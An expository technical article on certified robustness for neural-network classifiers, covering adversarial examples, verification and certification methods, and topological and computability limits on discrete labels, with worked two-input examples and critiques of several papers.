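# Certified robustness for classifiers with continuous inputs and discrete labels

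## What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given input. Most research on these proofs concerns neural networks, which are functions made of many layers of simple arithmetic, with constants learned from examples. A network that classifies images takes a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and outputs a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". The numbers can change by arbitrarily small amounts, but there are only finitely many labels, so a small change in the numbers either leaves the label the same or replaces it with another one.

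Trained networks are very sensitive to carefully chosen changes to their inputs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the change to an image that would most increase a network's error. They found changes that a person can hardly see but that made the network misclassify the image. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such adversarial examples as inputs with small, deliberately worst-case perturbations, to which a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Commercial systems still have this weakness. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2 with attack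 techniques more than a decade old.

### Labels, margins and distances

A classifier is a function from R^d, the set of lists of d real numbers, to a finite set of labels. It usually computes a real-valued score for each label, which varies continuously with the input, and returns the label with the largest score. The margin at an input is the largest score minus the second largest, so a margin of zero means a tie. The decision boundary is the set of inputs that have differently labelled inputs arbitrarily close to them. Every input on the boundary has a margin of zero, because if the margin were positive, continuity of the scores would give all sufficiently close inputs the same label.

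Defining "close" requires a norm, which measures the size of a change. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. All inputs within distance ε of x form the perturbation ball around x, which in two dimensions is a disc under l2 and a square under l∞. The choice of norm matters for images because an l∞ ball lets every pixel change by up to ε at once, while an l2 ball limits the combined size of the changes, which can be concentrated in a few pixels or spread over many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an l2 distance of 1.0 is enough to move one pixel through its full range of 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

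A classifier is locally robust at x, for a given ε, if its label is constant on the perturbation ball around x:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the label of x′ equals the label of x.

Local robustness at an input x fails if any x′ within ε of x has a different label. Global robustness requires every two inputs within ε of each other to share a label. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) points out that some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary, so no classifier that uses more than one label can meet this requirement. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) interprets certified robustness as this global property and argues that efforts to deliver it are futile. The objection is correct if a single ε applies to all inputs, but a certificate concerns one input, and its radius can shrink towards zero as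 inputs approach the boundary.

The true radius at x is the distance from x to the decision boundary. A certified radius is a distance within which the label is proven to be constant. It may be smaller than the true radius, often much smaller, but it cannot be larger if the proof is correct.

### An example with two inputs

A classifier small enough to draw on paper makes these definitions concrete. It takes two real numbers, x1 and x2, and computes

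h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

s = h1 + h2 − 1.

The label is "plus" when s > 0 and "minus" otherwise. The operation max(0, ·), or ReLU, is standard in neural networks, so this is a network with two hidden units. It fits the general definition if "plus" has the score s and "minus" has the constant score 0, which makes the margin the absolute value of s.

The formula for s depends on which of the two hidden units is positive, and each case contributes its own piece of the boundary s = 0.

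| Positive units | Formula for s | Piece of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 2·x1 − 1 | the vertical segment from (1/2, −1/2) to (1/2, 1/2) |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 − 1 | a ray from (1/2, 1/2), running up and to the left |
| h2 only | x1 − x2 − 1 | a ray from (1/2, −1/2), running down and to the left |
| neither | −1 | none |

The "minus" region is therefore a wedge that opens to the left, with its tip cut off by the line x1 = 1/2. Every point outside the region is "plus".

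At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1, so s = 1 and the label is "plus". Since max(0, a) is never smaller than a, the sum h1 + h2 is at least (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, so every input with x1 > 1/2 is "plus". Reaching a "minus" input from (1, 0) therefore requires lowering x1 by at least 1/2. The point (1/2, 0) is "minus" because s = 0 there, and it is exactly 1/2 away, so the true l2 radius at (1, 0) is 1/2.

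At (0, 2) the hidden units are 2 and 0, so again s = 1 and the label is "plus". Because h1 + h2 is at least x1 + x2, every "minus" input satisfies x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The Euclidean distance from (0, 2) to the line x1 + x2 = 1 is (0 + 2 − 1)/√2 = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The nearest point on the line, (−1/2, 3/2), is "minus", so the true l2 radius at (0, 2) is 1/√2.

The two inputs have the same margin but different radii. Moving straight to the nearest boundary point lowers s by 2 per unit of distance when starting from (1, 0), but only by √2 when starting from (0, 2), so the margin alone does not determine the distance to the boundary. Under l∞, however, both radii equal 1/2. The step from (0, 2) to (−1/2, 3/2) changes each coordinate by 1/2, and no smaller change can lower x1 + x2 by 1.

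### Checking a distance and finding one

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) separates two tasks that often go by the same name. Verification takes a classifier, an input x and a distance ε, and checks whether the classifier is robust at x for that ε. Certification takes only the classifier and x, and returns a radius for which the classifier is robust at x. At (1, 0) in the example, a verifier given the l2 distance 0.4 should report "robust", and given 0.6 it should report a counterexample such as (0.45, 0), where s = −0.1. A certifier might return 0.3 at the same input, which is correct but not the largest possible radius.

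A verifier that always returns an answer can serve as a certifier if we use bisection to choose the distances it checks. At (1, 0), the check fails for distance 1 and also for 1/2, because the ball of radius 1/2 just touches the "minus" point (1/2, 0). The check passes for 1/4, 3/8 and 7/16, and further queries approach 1/2 from below.

Both tasks reduce to one minimization. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, formulate it as finding, for each rival label, the smallest value in the ball of the correct label's score minus the rival's score. If all these minima are positive, the classifier assigns the correct label everywhere in the ball. In the ball of l2 radius 0.4 around (1, 0), the minimum of s is 0.2, at (0.6, 0), so the label does not change within the ball.

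The exact minimum settles every case, but finding it for a large network can take a great deal of computation, so many methods compute a lower bound instead. In the example, a lower bound of 0.05 would still prove robustness, but with a lower bound of −0.3 the verifier would have to return "unknown", even though the label is constant. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and complete if it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, so the difficulty lies in certifying a useful share of inputs while remaining sound.

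A yearly competition has compared verification tools since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, held in Lisbon. A typical task consists of a network, one image, a distance ε and a time limit. Under the 2025 rules, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned none, and a wrong verdict lost 150 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

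A deterministic method never certifies a non-robust input, but a probabilistic one may do so with a small probability, at most α, that its designer fixes in advance. Cohen and colleagues, whose method draws 100,000 random samples for each image, set α to 0.1%. This limits the chance that the samples are misleading. When they are not, the label is constant on the whole ball, not just on 99.9% of it. Over 10,000 test images, the expected number of faulty certificates is at most ten.

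### Stable labels and correct labels

The definition of robustness does not refer to the true label, so a certificate can hold for a wrong prediction. If a network classifies a photograph of a cat as "dog", a certificate at that photograph proves that the network also classifies every nearby image as "dog". Brau and colleagues stress this point and add that certifying correctness would require access to the true label at the time of use, which no existing method has.

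Certified accuracy at ε is the share of inputs in a labelled test set that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least ε. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, one classifier that Cohen and colleagues built labelled 67% of test images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certified l2 radius of at least 0.5. The remaining 18% were labelled correctly but not certified at that radius. Some of these images have a counterexample within 0.5, while others are safe but the method found no proof. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose label stays the same everywhere within distance ε.

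A certified label can be correct at the centre of the ball and wrong elsewhere in it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a certified accuracy of 87% at an l∞ distance of 0.4, where pixels run from 0 to 1. They altered digits within that distance to change what a person would read, for instance turning a 3 into a 5. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those the researchers altered by hand. The certificates were valid, because the classifier's label did not change, but the distance was large enough to include images that deserved a different label. Choosing ε amounts to assuming that everything in the ball belongs to the same class, and the proof does not test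 that assumption.

### Why surviving attacks is not a proof

Researchers usually test a classifier's robustness by attacking it. The standard method, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point in the perturbation ball and takes small steps that reduce the margin, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it. If it finds no counterexample, it restarts from another point. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust within the ball, because it finds an input there with a different label. A failed attack shows only that this particular attack found no such input, as Cohen and colleagues note. The ball contains infinitely many points, so an attack cannot check them all, and stronger attacks have broken many defences that withstood earlier ones.

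Li and colleagues describe attacks and certificates as approaching the same quantity from opposite sides. In the example, an attack that finds the "minus" point (0.4, 0) shows that the true radius at (1, 0) is at most 0.6, and a certificate of 0.3 shows that it is at least 0.3. Attacks and certificates bound accuracy in the same way. Brau and colleagues report that the best accuracy against known attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, is 74%. This figure is not certified, and a better attack could lower it.

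*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence of how much attacks can miss. The researchers trained 26 small networks to mislabel certain planted points while resisting attack everywhere else nearby. They then ran projected gradient descent, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks, and discarded every case in which an attack succeeded. This left 206 planted counterexamples. In the two networks where the researchers measured this distance, the points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs the network labeled correctly, in balls of radius 0.2 and 0.5, which helps explain why a search by small steps missed them.

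The same benchmark revealed errors in verifiers. A proof that a verifier is sound applies to the program only if the program computes what the proof describes. On one network with nine such inputs, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which placed first and second in the 2025 competition, each wrongly certified all nine in one of its settings. Both used a software library whose code for one type of layer relied on a false assumption. The library's developers have since corrected the error.

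### The kinds of certificate

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists Lipschitz networks, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main ways to bound the true radius from below. A Lipschitz certificate divides the margin by a bound on how fast the scores can change, which gives a distance. Randomized smoothing takes a vote among the classifier's labels for many noisy copies of the input and derives a radius from the size of the majority. Formal verification bounds the scores over the whole perturbation ball, and its exact variants split the problem into smaller cases until each has a proof or a counterexample. Classifiers that can abstain offer another way. They output ⊥ wherever they cannot certify a label, which leaves a strip of abstentions between regions with different labels.

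## Why no non-constant classifier is continuous

A network's scores vary continuously with its input, but its label cannot unless every input gets the same label. To state this exactly, we need a distance between labels, usually the discrete metric, which is 0 if two labels are equal and 1 if they differ. A classifier N is continuous at x if, for any positive tolerance, all inputs close enough to x have labels within that tolerance of N(x). When the tolerance is below 1, those labels must equal N(x), so N is continuous at x exactly when it is locally robust at x for some ε > 0.

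*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) proves that a classifier on the cube [−M, M]^n is continuous only if it is constant. The proof uses the cube's connectedness, which means that the cube is not the union of two disjoint, non-empty open sets. (A set is open if every point in it has a ball around it whose inputs all belong to the set.) Suppose a classifier N is continuous and uses at least two labels. Let a be one of these labels, U the set of inputs with label a, and V the set of all other inputs. By continuity, each input has a ball around it on which the label does not change, so U and V are both open. But they are also disjoint and non-empty and together fill the cube, which contradicts connectedness.

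The proof works unchanged for R^d and for any other connected set of inputs. *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (Turnbull and Čevora, 2023) states a version for compact spaces, but compactness is not enough. The union of two disjoint, closed, bounded intervals is compact, and a map that gives each interval its own label is continuous but not constant.

The theorem also rules out a Lipschitz bound on the labels. If the distance between N(x) and N(y) were at most L‖x − y‖, any two inputs closer than 1/L would have labels less than 1 apart, and so equal labels. N would then be continuous and therefore constant. The same argument works for any metric on a finite set of labels, with the smallest distance between distinct labels in place of 1. The Lipschitz bounds in robustness certificates are therefore bounds on scores. In the two-input example from the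 previous section, the score s changes by at most 2 per unit of l2 distance, while the label jumps at (1/2, 0).

A map to finitely many labels also cannot preserve distances, even approximately. If there are k labels, then among any k + 1 equally spaced inputs on a segment of length ℓ, two must share a label. Their labels are at distance 0, but the inputs are at least ℓ/k apart. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so the diagonal of the input cube has l2 length √3072, or about 55.4. Any map from these images to ten labels therefore gets at least one distance wrong by 5.5 or more. On all of R^d the error is unbounded, since ℓ can be arbitrarily large. A classifier doesn't need to preserve distances, because it is supposed to give the same label to very different photographs of cats.

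### Walking from one label to another

A more elementary argument shows why global robustness fails for every ε. If two inputs a and b have different labels, the segment between them can be divided into equal steps no longer than ε. At least one step must change the label, so its endpoints are within ε of each other but have different labels. In the two-input example, going from (1, 0) to (0, 0) in steps of 0.1 gives "plus" as far as (0.6, 0) and "minus" from (0.5, 0) onwards.

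The pair found may depend on ε, but bisection produces a single input at which robustness fails for every ε. It checks the label at the midpoint of the segment, keeps a half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. The segments shrink to a point z, and every ball around z contains inputs with different labels, so z lies on the decision boundary.

The chain argument, unlike the connectedness theorem, also applies to stored images. Their pixel values come in steps of 1/255, and every function on such a finite grid is continuous because each grid point is isolated. But we can still turn any image into any other by changing one pixel at a time by 1/255. If the classifier is non-constant, the label must change at some step, so for every l∞ distance ε of at least 1/255, there are two images within ε of each other with different labels. Izza and Marques-Silva make the same observation about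 features that take discrete values.

### Does this make certificates impossible?

Izza and Marques-Silva argue from this failure of global robustness that robustness "cannot be certified". They illustrate the argument with a model that has one real-valued feature. The training inputs are 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 with label 1. A linear classifier fitted to these points with a standard software package changes its label from 0 to 1 at x = 0.6946. The closest training input, 0.7, is about 0.0054 above this threshold, so someone who tested only the training inputs would declare the model robust for every ε below 0.0054. Izza and Marques-Silva call this an error, since at x = 0.6946 the model is not robust for any ε. They extend the criticism to the yearly verification competition and write that any classifier declared locally robust "is guaranteed not to be so".

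That does not follow. A certificate of radius 0.005 at the input 0.7 states that every x from 0.695 to 0.705 has label 1. This is true, and what happens at 0.6946, outside that interval, cannot make it false. The same goes for the competition's verdicts. The objection confuses two statements that differ in the order of their quantifiers:

- *Uniform:* there is an ε > 0 such that, for every input x, the label is constant within ε of x.
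- *Pointwise:* for every input x off the decision boundary, there is an ε > 0 such that the label is constant within ε of x.

The chain argument refutes the uniform statement for every non-constant classifier, but the pointwise statement is true of every classifier by the definition of the boundary. In the one-feature model, the true radius at x is |x − 0.6946|, which is 0.3054 at x = 1, 0.0054 at x = 0.7, and zero only at the threshold. In general, moving an input by a distance d changes its radius by at most d, so the radius shrinks gradually to zero as the input approaches the boundary.

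The objection has some force against a definition that Izza and Marques-Silva quote from Cohen and colleagues, which requires a guarantee "for any input". If this means a positive radius at every input, including those on the boundary, the label would be continuous everywhere, which the connectedness theorem rules out even if the radius varies. The definition needs an exception for boundary inputs. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, build a logic on the pointwise notion, in which a label is robust at an input if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of that input. The inputs with a robust label are then exactly those off the boundary.

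The opposite mistake is to assume that a uniform radius exists. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) write in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* that almost all popular classifiers are continuous almost everywhere. They take this to mean that two inputs within a fixed δ of each other, measured on the features the classifier extracts, share a label with probability 1. Even a linear classifier violates this condition if inputs occur with positive probability just to either side of its boundary. A linear classifier does satisfy the standard notion of continuity almost everywhere, which lets δ depend on the input and requires only that the inputs where the label jumps have total measure zero.

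A weaker global property can hold with a single ε. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) requires two inputs to be more than ε apart only if the network assigns them to different classes, both with high confidence. The chain argument does not refute this property, because a chain from one label to the other can pass through inputs with low confidence. Suppose the confidences at each input add up to 1, and each changes by at most L per unit of distance. If x has label a and y has label b, both with confidence at least τ > 1/2, then the confidence in a is at least τ at x and at most 1 − τ at y. It therefore falls by at least 2τ − 1, so x and y are at least (2τ − 1)/L apart, and the property holds for every smaller ε.

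Changing what the classifier returns can also restore continuity. Zhou and colleagues replace single labels with sets of labels. In their example, the original classifier returns c1 on [−1, 0] and c2 on (0, 1]. The modified classifier returns {c1} below 0, {c2} above 0 and {c1, c2} at 0, and this map is continuous in a topology that treats a smaller set as more precise information. They prove that any such continuous replacement for a non-constant classifier must return more than one label at some input. The tightest replacement does so only on the boundary. Abstention follows the same idea, with ⊥ in place of the set of labels.

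Inputs close to the boundary can have valid certificates, but the radius must be chosen carefully. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) builds test cases around a boundary defined by a polynomial equation μ(x) = 0. Each case places the input so that a known boundary point lies just outside the ball of radius ε around it, by a chosen buffer δ. Another branch of the boundary could still pass through the ball and make the case non-robust, so the researchers search the ball for the smallest value of μ² and discard the case if they find one below 10⁻⁶.

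### Classes with a gap between them

The connectedness theorem applies to a classifier on the whole input space. The inputs that matter may form several separate pieces, and then the boundary can run through the gaps between them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, show how to build a classifier that takes advantage of this. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Give label i the score

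s_i(x) = −(distance from x to class i) / r

and choose the label with the largest score. The distance from x to a class changes by at most as much as x moves, so each score is 1/r-Lipschitz. At an input that belongs to class y, the score for y is 0 and every other score is at most −2. Moving by less than r lowers the score for y by less than 1 and raises each rival by less than 1, so y still has the largest score. The classifier therefore labels every input in every class correctly and is robust there for every radius below r. At exactly r a tie can occur, halfway between two inputs that are 2r apart.

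In the one-feature model, the closest training inputs with different labels are 0.4 and 0.7, so r = 0.15. Scores built from distances put the threshold at 0.55, which gives every training input a radius of at least 0.15. That is nearly 28 times the fitted model's radius at 0.7, which is only 0.0054 because the fitting procedure put the threshold so close to that input.

A classifier's robustness radius cannot exceed half the distance between classes. If a classifier were correct throughout balls of radius r around two inputs from different classes that were at most 2r apart, their midpoint would need two labels. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) proves this limit for finite samples and shows that the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest sample point, attains it. When the classes overlap, no classifier can be robustly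 correct on every input. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) describes the best possible classifier in this case. It assigns each label a region, with the regions 2r apart, to maximize the probability that an input falls in the region of its true label. For r = 0, this is the Bayes optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors on unperturbed inputs.

Yang and colleagues measured the gaps in four image datasets under l∞ by finding each image's nearest neighbour with a different label. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes. The last column gives the results for labels they assigned at random.

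| Dataset | Usual ε in experiments | Smallest gap within training set | Smallest gap, test to training set | Smallest gap within training set, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the true labels, every gap exceeds 2ε. The researchers got these figures after leaving out a few images, including three of the 73,257 SVHN training images, one of which was a duplicate with two different labels. They conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on such data. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier constructed a distribution on which the two do conflict. The separation theorem does not apply to that distribution because its classes overlap, since Gaussian noise can take any value.

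The measured gaps are weaker evidence about the underlying classes than they might seem. Any finite set of distinct images, each with one label, has a positive gap, and adding images can never widen it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the gap exceeds 2ε even when the labels are random, so there it mainly reflects how far apart images are in general. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the classes may come closer together than the samples do, and argue that such close pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

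In MNIST, some classes as people read them are much closer than the measured separation of 0.737. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 within an l∞ distance of 0.4, so those two classes are at most 0.4 apart, and no classifier can agree with people on both at a radius above 0.2. If every image in the cube had to have a correct label, including blends of two digits, the distance between classes would be zero.

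Training may also fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test images and reached at least 99.9% accuracy under attack on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Without that access, their best network on CIFAR-10 reached 52% under the same kind of attack. Networks of ordinary size can therefore fit the data and resist these attacks, although resisting them is weaker than having a certificate. But training on a finite sample did not produce the same resistance on new CIFAR-10 images.

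### Does every boundary have a continuous score?

All of this assumes that continuous scores can produce a discontinuous label. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023), in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, dispute that this is always possible. They consider two labels, given by the sign of a real function h, and ask when a continuous h can have a given boundary M as its zero set. They assume that the inputs lie in a domain of holomorphy, a region of complex space where some complex-differentiable (holomorphic) function cannot be extended beyond the region. They also assume that M is the zero set of a non-constant holomorphic function near each of its points. By their theorem, a continuous h then exists if and only if a single holomorphic function on the whole domain has M as its zero set. On some domains with holes no such function exists, and Barati and colleagues infer that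 ordinary continuous networks may be unable to represent some accurate and robust boundaries.

Every non-constant classifier on R^d agrees, except on its decision boundary, with a classifier that takes the largest of several continuous scores. Let the score of label i at x be the distance from x to the set of inputs that do not have label i. Each score is 1-Lipschitz and therefore continuous. If x has label i and lies off the boundary, the score of label i is positive and every other score is 0, because x itself does not have any other label. The largest score therefore gives the right label, and the margin equals the true radius. On the boundary, all scores are 0.

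The same idea works for the sign of a single function if we multiply the label, written as +1 or −1, by the distance to M. Barati and colleagues use nearly this formula in one direction of their proof, but with the absolute value of a holomorphic function where the distance would suffice. In the other direction, they divide a local holomorphic function by h and treat the quotient as continuous and never zero, although both functions vanish on M. For example, z/|z| has no limit at 0. The obstacle on domains with holes is real, but it concerns functions that equal the local holomorphic ones times a continuous factor that is never zero, which is a much stronger condition than having the same zero set.

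The experiments by Barati and colleagues do not show an obstacle to continuity either. On MNIST, a model trained on ordinary digits labelled 89.0% of them correctly, and another trained on adversarial digits labelled 90.0% of those correctly. A single model trained on both kinds reached 88.6% and 88.0%. They attribute such losses to continuity but leave the question open pending a proof. However, two finite sets of images with no image in common are a positive distance apart, so an average of the two models' scores, suitably weighted by the distance to each set, is continuous and matches each model exactly on its own set. The loss must therefore come from the single model's size or training.

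Another topological argument relies on the fact that no continuous map between spaces of different dimension is both one-to-one and onto. *Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance* (2023) argues that trained classifiers reduce the dimension of their inputs while keeping the outputs for different inputs distinct, so they must approximate discontinuous functions, which leads to adversarial examples. The paper acknowledges that the networks are continuous and are one-to-one only over a finite dataset, not over all inputs. The theorem does not apply in that case, because a continuous map can reduce the dimension of finitely many points and still keep them distinct. For example, projecting finitely many points in the plane onto a line does so for almost any direction of projection. The paper's experiments with autoencoders, networks that reconstruct their own input, find that narrower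 middle layers make the output more sensitive to adversarial changes than to random ones. This sensitivity reflects how steep a continuous function is, which a Lipschitz constant measures.

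## What a computer can decide about labels of real-valued inputs

Most real numbers have infinitely many digits, and a program that gives an answer has read only finitely many of them. A classifier that uses more than one label on R^d is discontinuous somewhere, so no program can compute its label at every input.

### Inputs that arrive as approximations

The standard model of computation on real numbers goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. The machine receives an input x as a sequence of rational numbers q_1, q_2, q_3, ..., where q_k differs from x by at most 2^−k. For an input in R^d, each coordinate has its own sequence. The machine can read as many terms as it needs, but it must produce an output after reading finitely many. A function is computable if one machine produces the correct output for every input in the domain, whichever sequence represents that input. If the function's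 values are real numbers, the output is also a sequence of approximations. A label is a whole number, so an approximation with an error below 1/2 determines it, and the machine can stop.

Decimal digits would be a worse model of real-valued inputs than approximations, because a program that reads the digits of x one by one can't always print the digits of 3x. If x begins 0.3333, then 3x may be slightly less or slightly more than 1, and if the threes never end, the program can never safely print its first digit. A program that receives approximations of x can simply triple them to approximate 3x.

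In the two-input example, an input (x1, 0) has the label "plus" if x1 > 1/2 and "minus" otherwise. A machine can safely answer "plus" once some approximation q_k exceeds 1/2 + 2^−k, and "minus" once some q_k is below 1/2 − 2^−k. If x1 = 1, it can answer by the third approximation at the latest, and if x1 = 0.500001, by the 21st. If x1 = 1/2, it can never safely answer. Even if the first n approximations are all 0.5, x1 could still be 1/2 + 2^−n, which would make the label "plus".

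The same reasoning shows that a computable classifier is continuous. Suppose a machine labels x after reading n approximations, and each approximation q_k is within 2^−(k+1) of x in the l∞ norm, which is half the error the model allows. Any x′ within 2^−(n+1) of x is then within 2^−k of q_k for every k up to n, so a valid sequence for x′ could begin with the same n terms. The machine would stop at the same point and return the same label. The label is therefore constant within 2^−(n+1) of x, and the run is a robustness certificate with that radius. If the machine labels every input in R^d, the classifier is continuous everywhere, so it is constant by the connectedness theorem.

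### Bisection on the computable numbers

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker requirement, under which the machine only has to handle computable inputs. A number is computable if some program can approximate it to any desired accuracy. All rational numbers are computable, as are √2 and π, but almost all real numbers are not, because there are only countably many programs.

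The connectedness theorem does not apply to the computable numbers. Let c be a number that is not computable, and let a classifier label every computable number below c as 0 and every computable number above c as 1. No computable number equals c, so each one has a ball around it in which the label is constant. The classifier is therefore continuous on the computable numbers even though it uses two labels. Boche and colleagues base their impossibility result on the false premise that such a classifier must be discontinuous. The result is correct but needs a different proof.

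Suppose a machine labels every computable input in R^d and gives different labels to two of them, a and b. Midpoints of computable inputs are computable, so a program can carry out the bisection from the previous section by running the machine at each midpoint. The segments shrink to a point z, which the program approximates ever more closely with known error bounds, so z is also a computable input. The machine must label z after reading finitely many approximations, so every computable input close enough to z must get the same label. But the two ends of each segment have different labels, and both ends get arbitrarily close to z, which is a contradiction.

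This proof also applies to the classifier that changes its label at c. If a program could compute that classifier, bisection could approximate c to any precision, which no program can do.

### Semi-decidable classes

Boche and colleagues restate the condition in terms of classes, the sets of inputs that share a label. A set is decidable if a machine correctly outputs "yes" or "no" for every input in the domain. It is semi-decidable if a machine outputs "yes" for every input in the set and for no other input. The machine may run forever on inputs outside the set. A classifier is computable exactly when each of its classes is semi-decidable. Given a machine that computes the classifier, we can semi-decide class i by running the machine and outputting "yes" if it returns i. Conversely, given a machine that semi-decides each class, a program can run all the machines in parallel. Every input belongs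 to exactly one class, so exactly one machine outputs "yes", and the program returns the label of that machine's class.

It is hard to make every class semi-decidable because a program that answers "yes" after reading finitely many approximations of an input must also answer "yes" for nearby inputs. For example, the numbers above 1/2 form a semi-decidable set, and so do the numbers below 1/2, but 1/2 also needs a label, and the class that includes it is not semi-decidable. If machines must handle all real inputs, a set is semi-decidable exactly when a program can list balls, with rational centres and radii, whose union is the set. When the set is a class, the label is constant on each ball, so the list provides a robustness certificate for every input in the class.

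The difficulty disappears if there is a gap between the classes. Boche and colleagues give the example of a domain made up of the intervals (0, 1), with label 1, and (2, 3), with label 2. A computer can find the label by comparing 1.5 with a single approximation of the input that has an error of at most 1/2.

They also state that a classifier cannot be computable if two of its classes are at distance zero, but this is too strong. Let the inputs in (0, 1) have label 1 and those in (1, 2) have label 2. The distance between the classes is zero, but a machine can compute the label by refining its approximation of the input until it is clear on which side of 1 the input lies. This always happens because 1 is not in the domain, although there is no upper limit on how long it takes. The statement is correct if the domain is closed and bounded and the machine must label every real input in it. The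 classes of a computable classifier are then also closed and bounded, and two disjoint sets of this kind are a positive distance apart.

The same problem arises if we add a label for inputs that fit none of the known classes. Suppose we extend the domain in the gap example to the whole interval (0, 3) and label every number from 1 to 2 "neither". A program then has to distinguish 1 from numbers just below it. Boche and colleagues conclude that when the domain is connected, no program can exactly recognize the inputs that fit none of the known classes.

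### Flags for unreliable answers

Since no program can get every label right, we might accept one that is sometimes wrong but reports when it is. Numerical software does this with exit flags, which indicate whether a result is reliable. Let f be the function we want, g a computable approximation to it, and ε the error tolerance. An ideal flag returns 1 at x if |f(x) − g(x)| < ε, and 0 otherwise.

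This flag is itself a classifier with two labels, so on R^d it is computable only if it is constant, meaning that it approves every answer or rejects every answer. Boche and colleagues instead state that, on a connected domain, f has an approximation with a computable flag if and only if some computable function is within ε of f everywhere. The "only if" part fails when the approximation is wrong everywhere. For example, if f has the values 1 and 2 and g is always 17, the flag is always 0 and easy to compute, however hard f is to approximate. But such a flag does not help identify the unreliable inputs.

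A flag that only confirms good answers can exist. Let f be 1 for x ≥ 0 and −1 for x < 0, and approximate it by g(x) = (2/π)·arctan(x), as Boche and colleagues do for the sign function. With an error tolerance of ε = 0.1, g is acceptable when |x| is greater than about 6.31. A machine can confirm this for each such x after finitely many approximations of x, but it runs forever on all other inputs. Replacing x by 100x in the formula for g shrinks the unconfirmed interval to about ±0.063, but no continuous approximation can remove it. If the flag has not appeared, the error may still be acceptable, just as a classifier may be robust at an input that has no certificate.

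An earlier version of the paper, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), concludes from these results that digital hardware cannot run algorithms that recognize tasks they cannot solve and ask a person for help. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel had raised the question of whether autonomous systems can do this. The 2025 version claims only that nobody can guarantee that a self-driving car will ask for help wherever computability limits its performance, and adds that it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

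Even the cautious version applies only to flags that depend only on the real number x. A machine can instead read exactly ten approximations and answer "plus" if q_10 is above 1/2 + 2^−10, "minus" if q_10 is below 1/2 − 2^−10, and "ask a person" otherwise. This machine always stops and never gives a wrong label, and it answers "ask a person" only if x is within 2^−9, or about 0.002, of the threshold. The theorems allow this because the answer is not a function of x, so two measurements of the same quantity can produce different answers. At x = 0.5015, for example, q_10 = 0.5020 leads to "plus" and q_10 = 0.5007 leads to "ask a person".

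### Answers that may never arrive

Crook, Morgan and colleagues, in *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, allow a classifier to run forever. Their classifiers return either one of k labels or ⊥, which means that no answer ever arrives. The machine prints zeros until it computes a label, then prints the label's code. Because ⊥ is an endless row of zeros, an observer can never tell it from a label that is still to come. An explicit refusal to answer would instead act as one more label.

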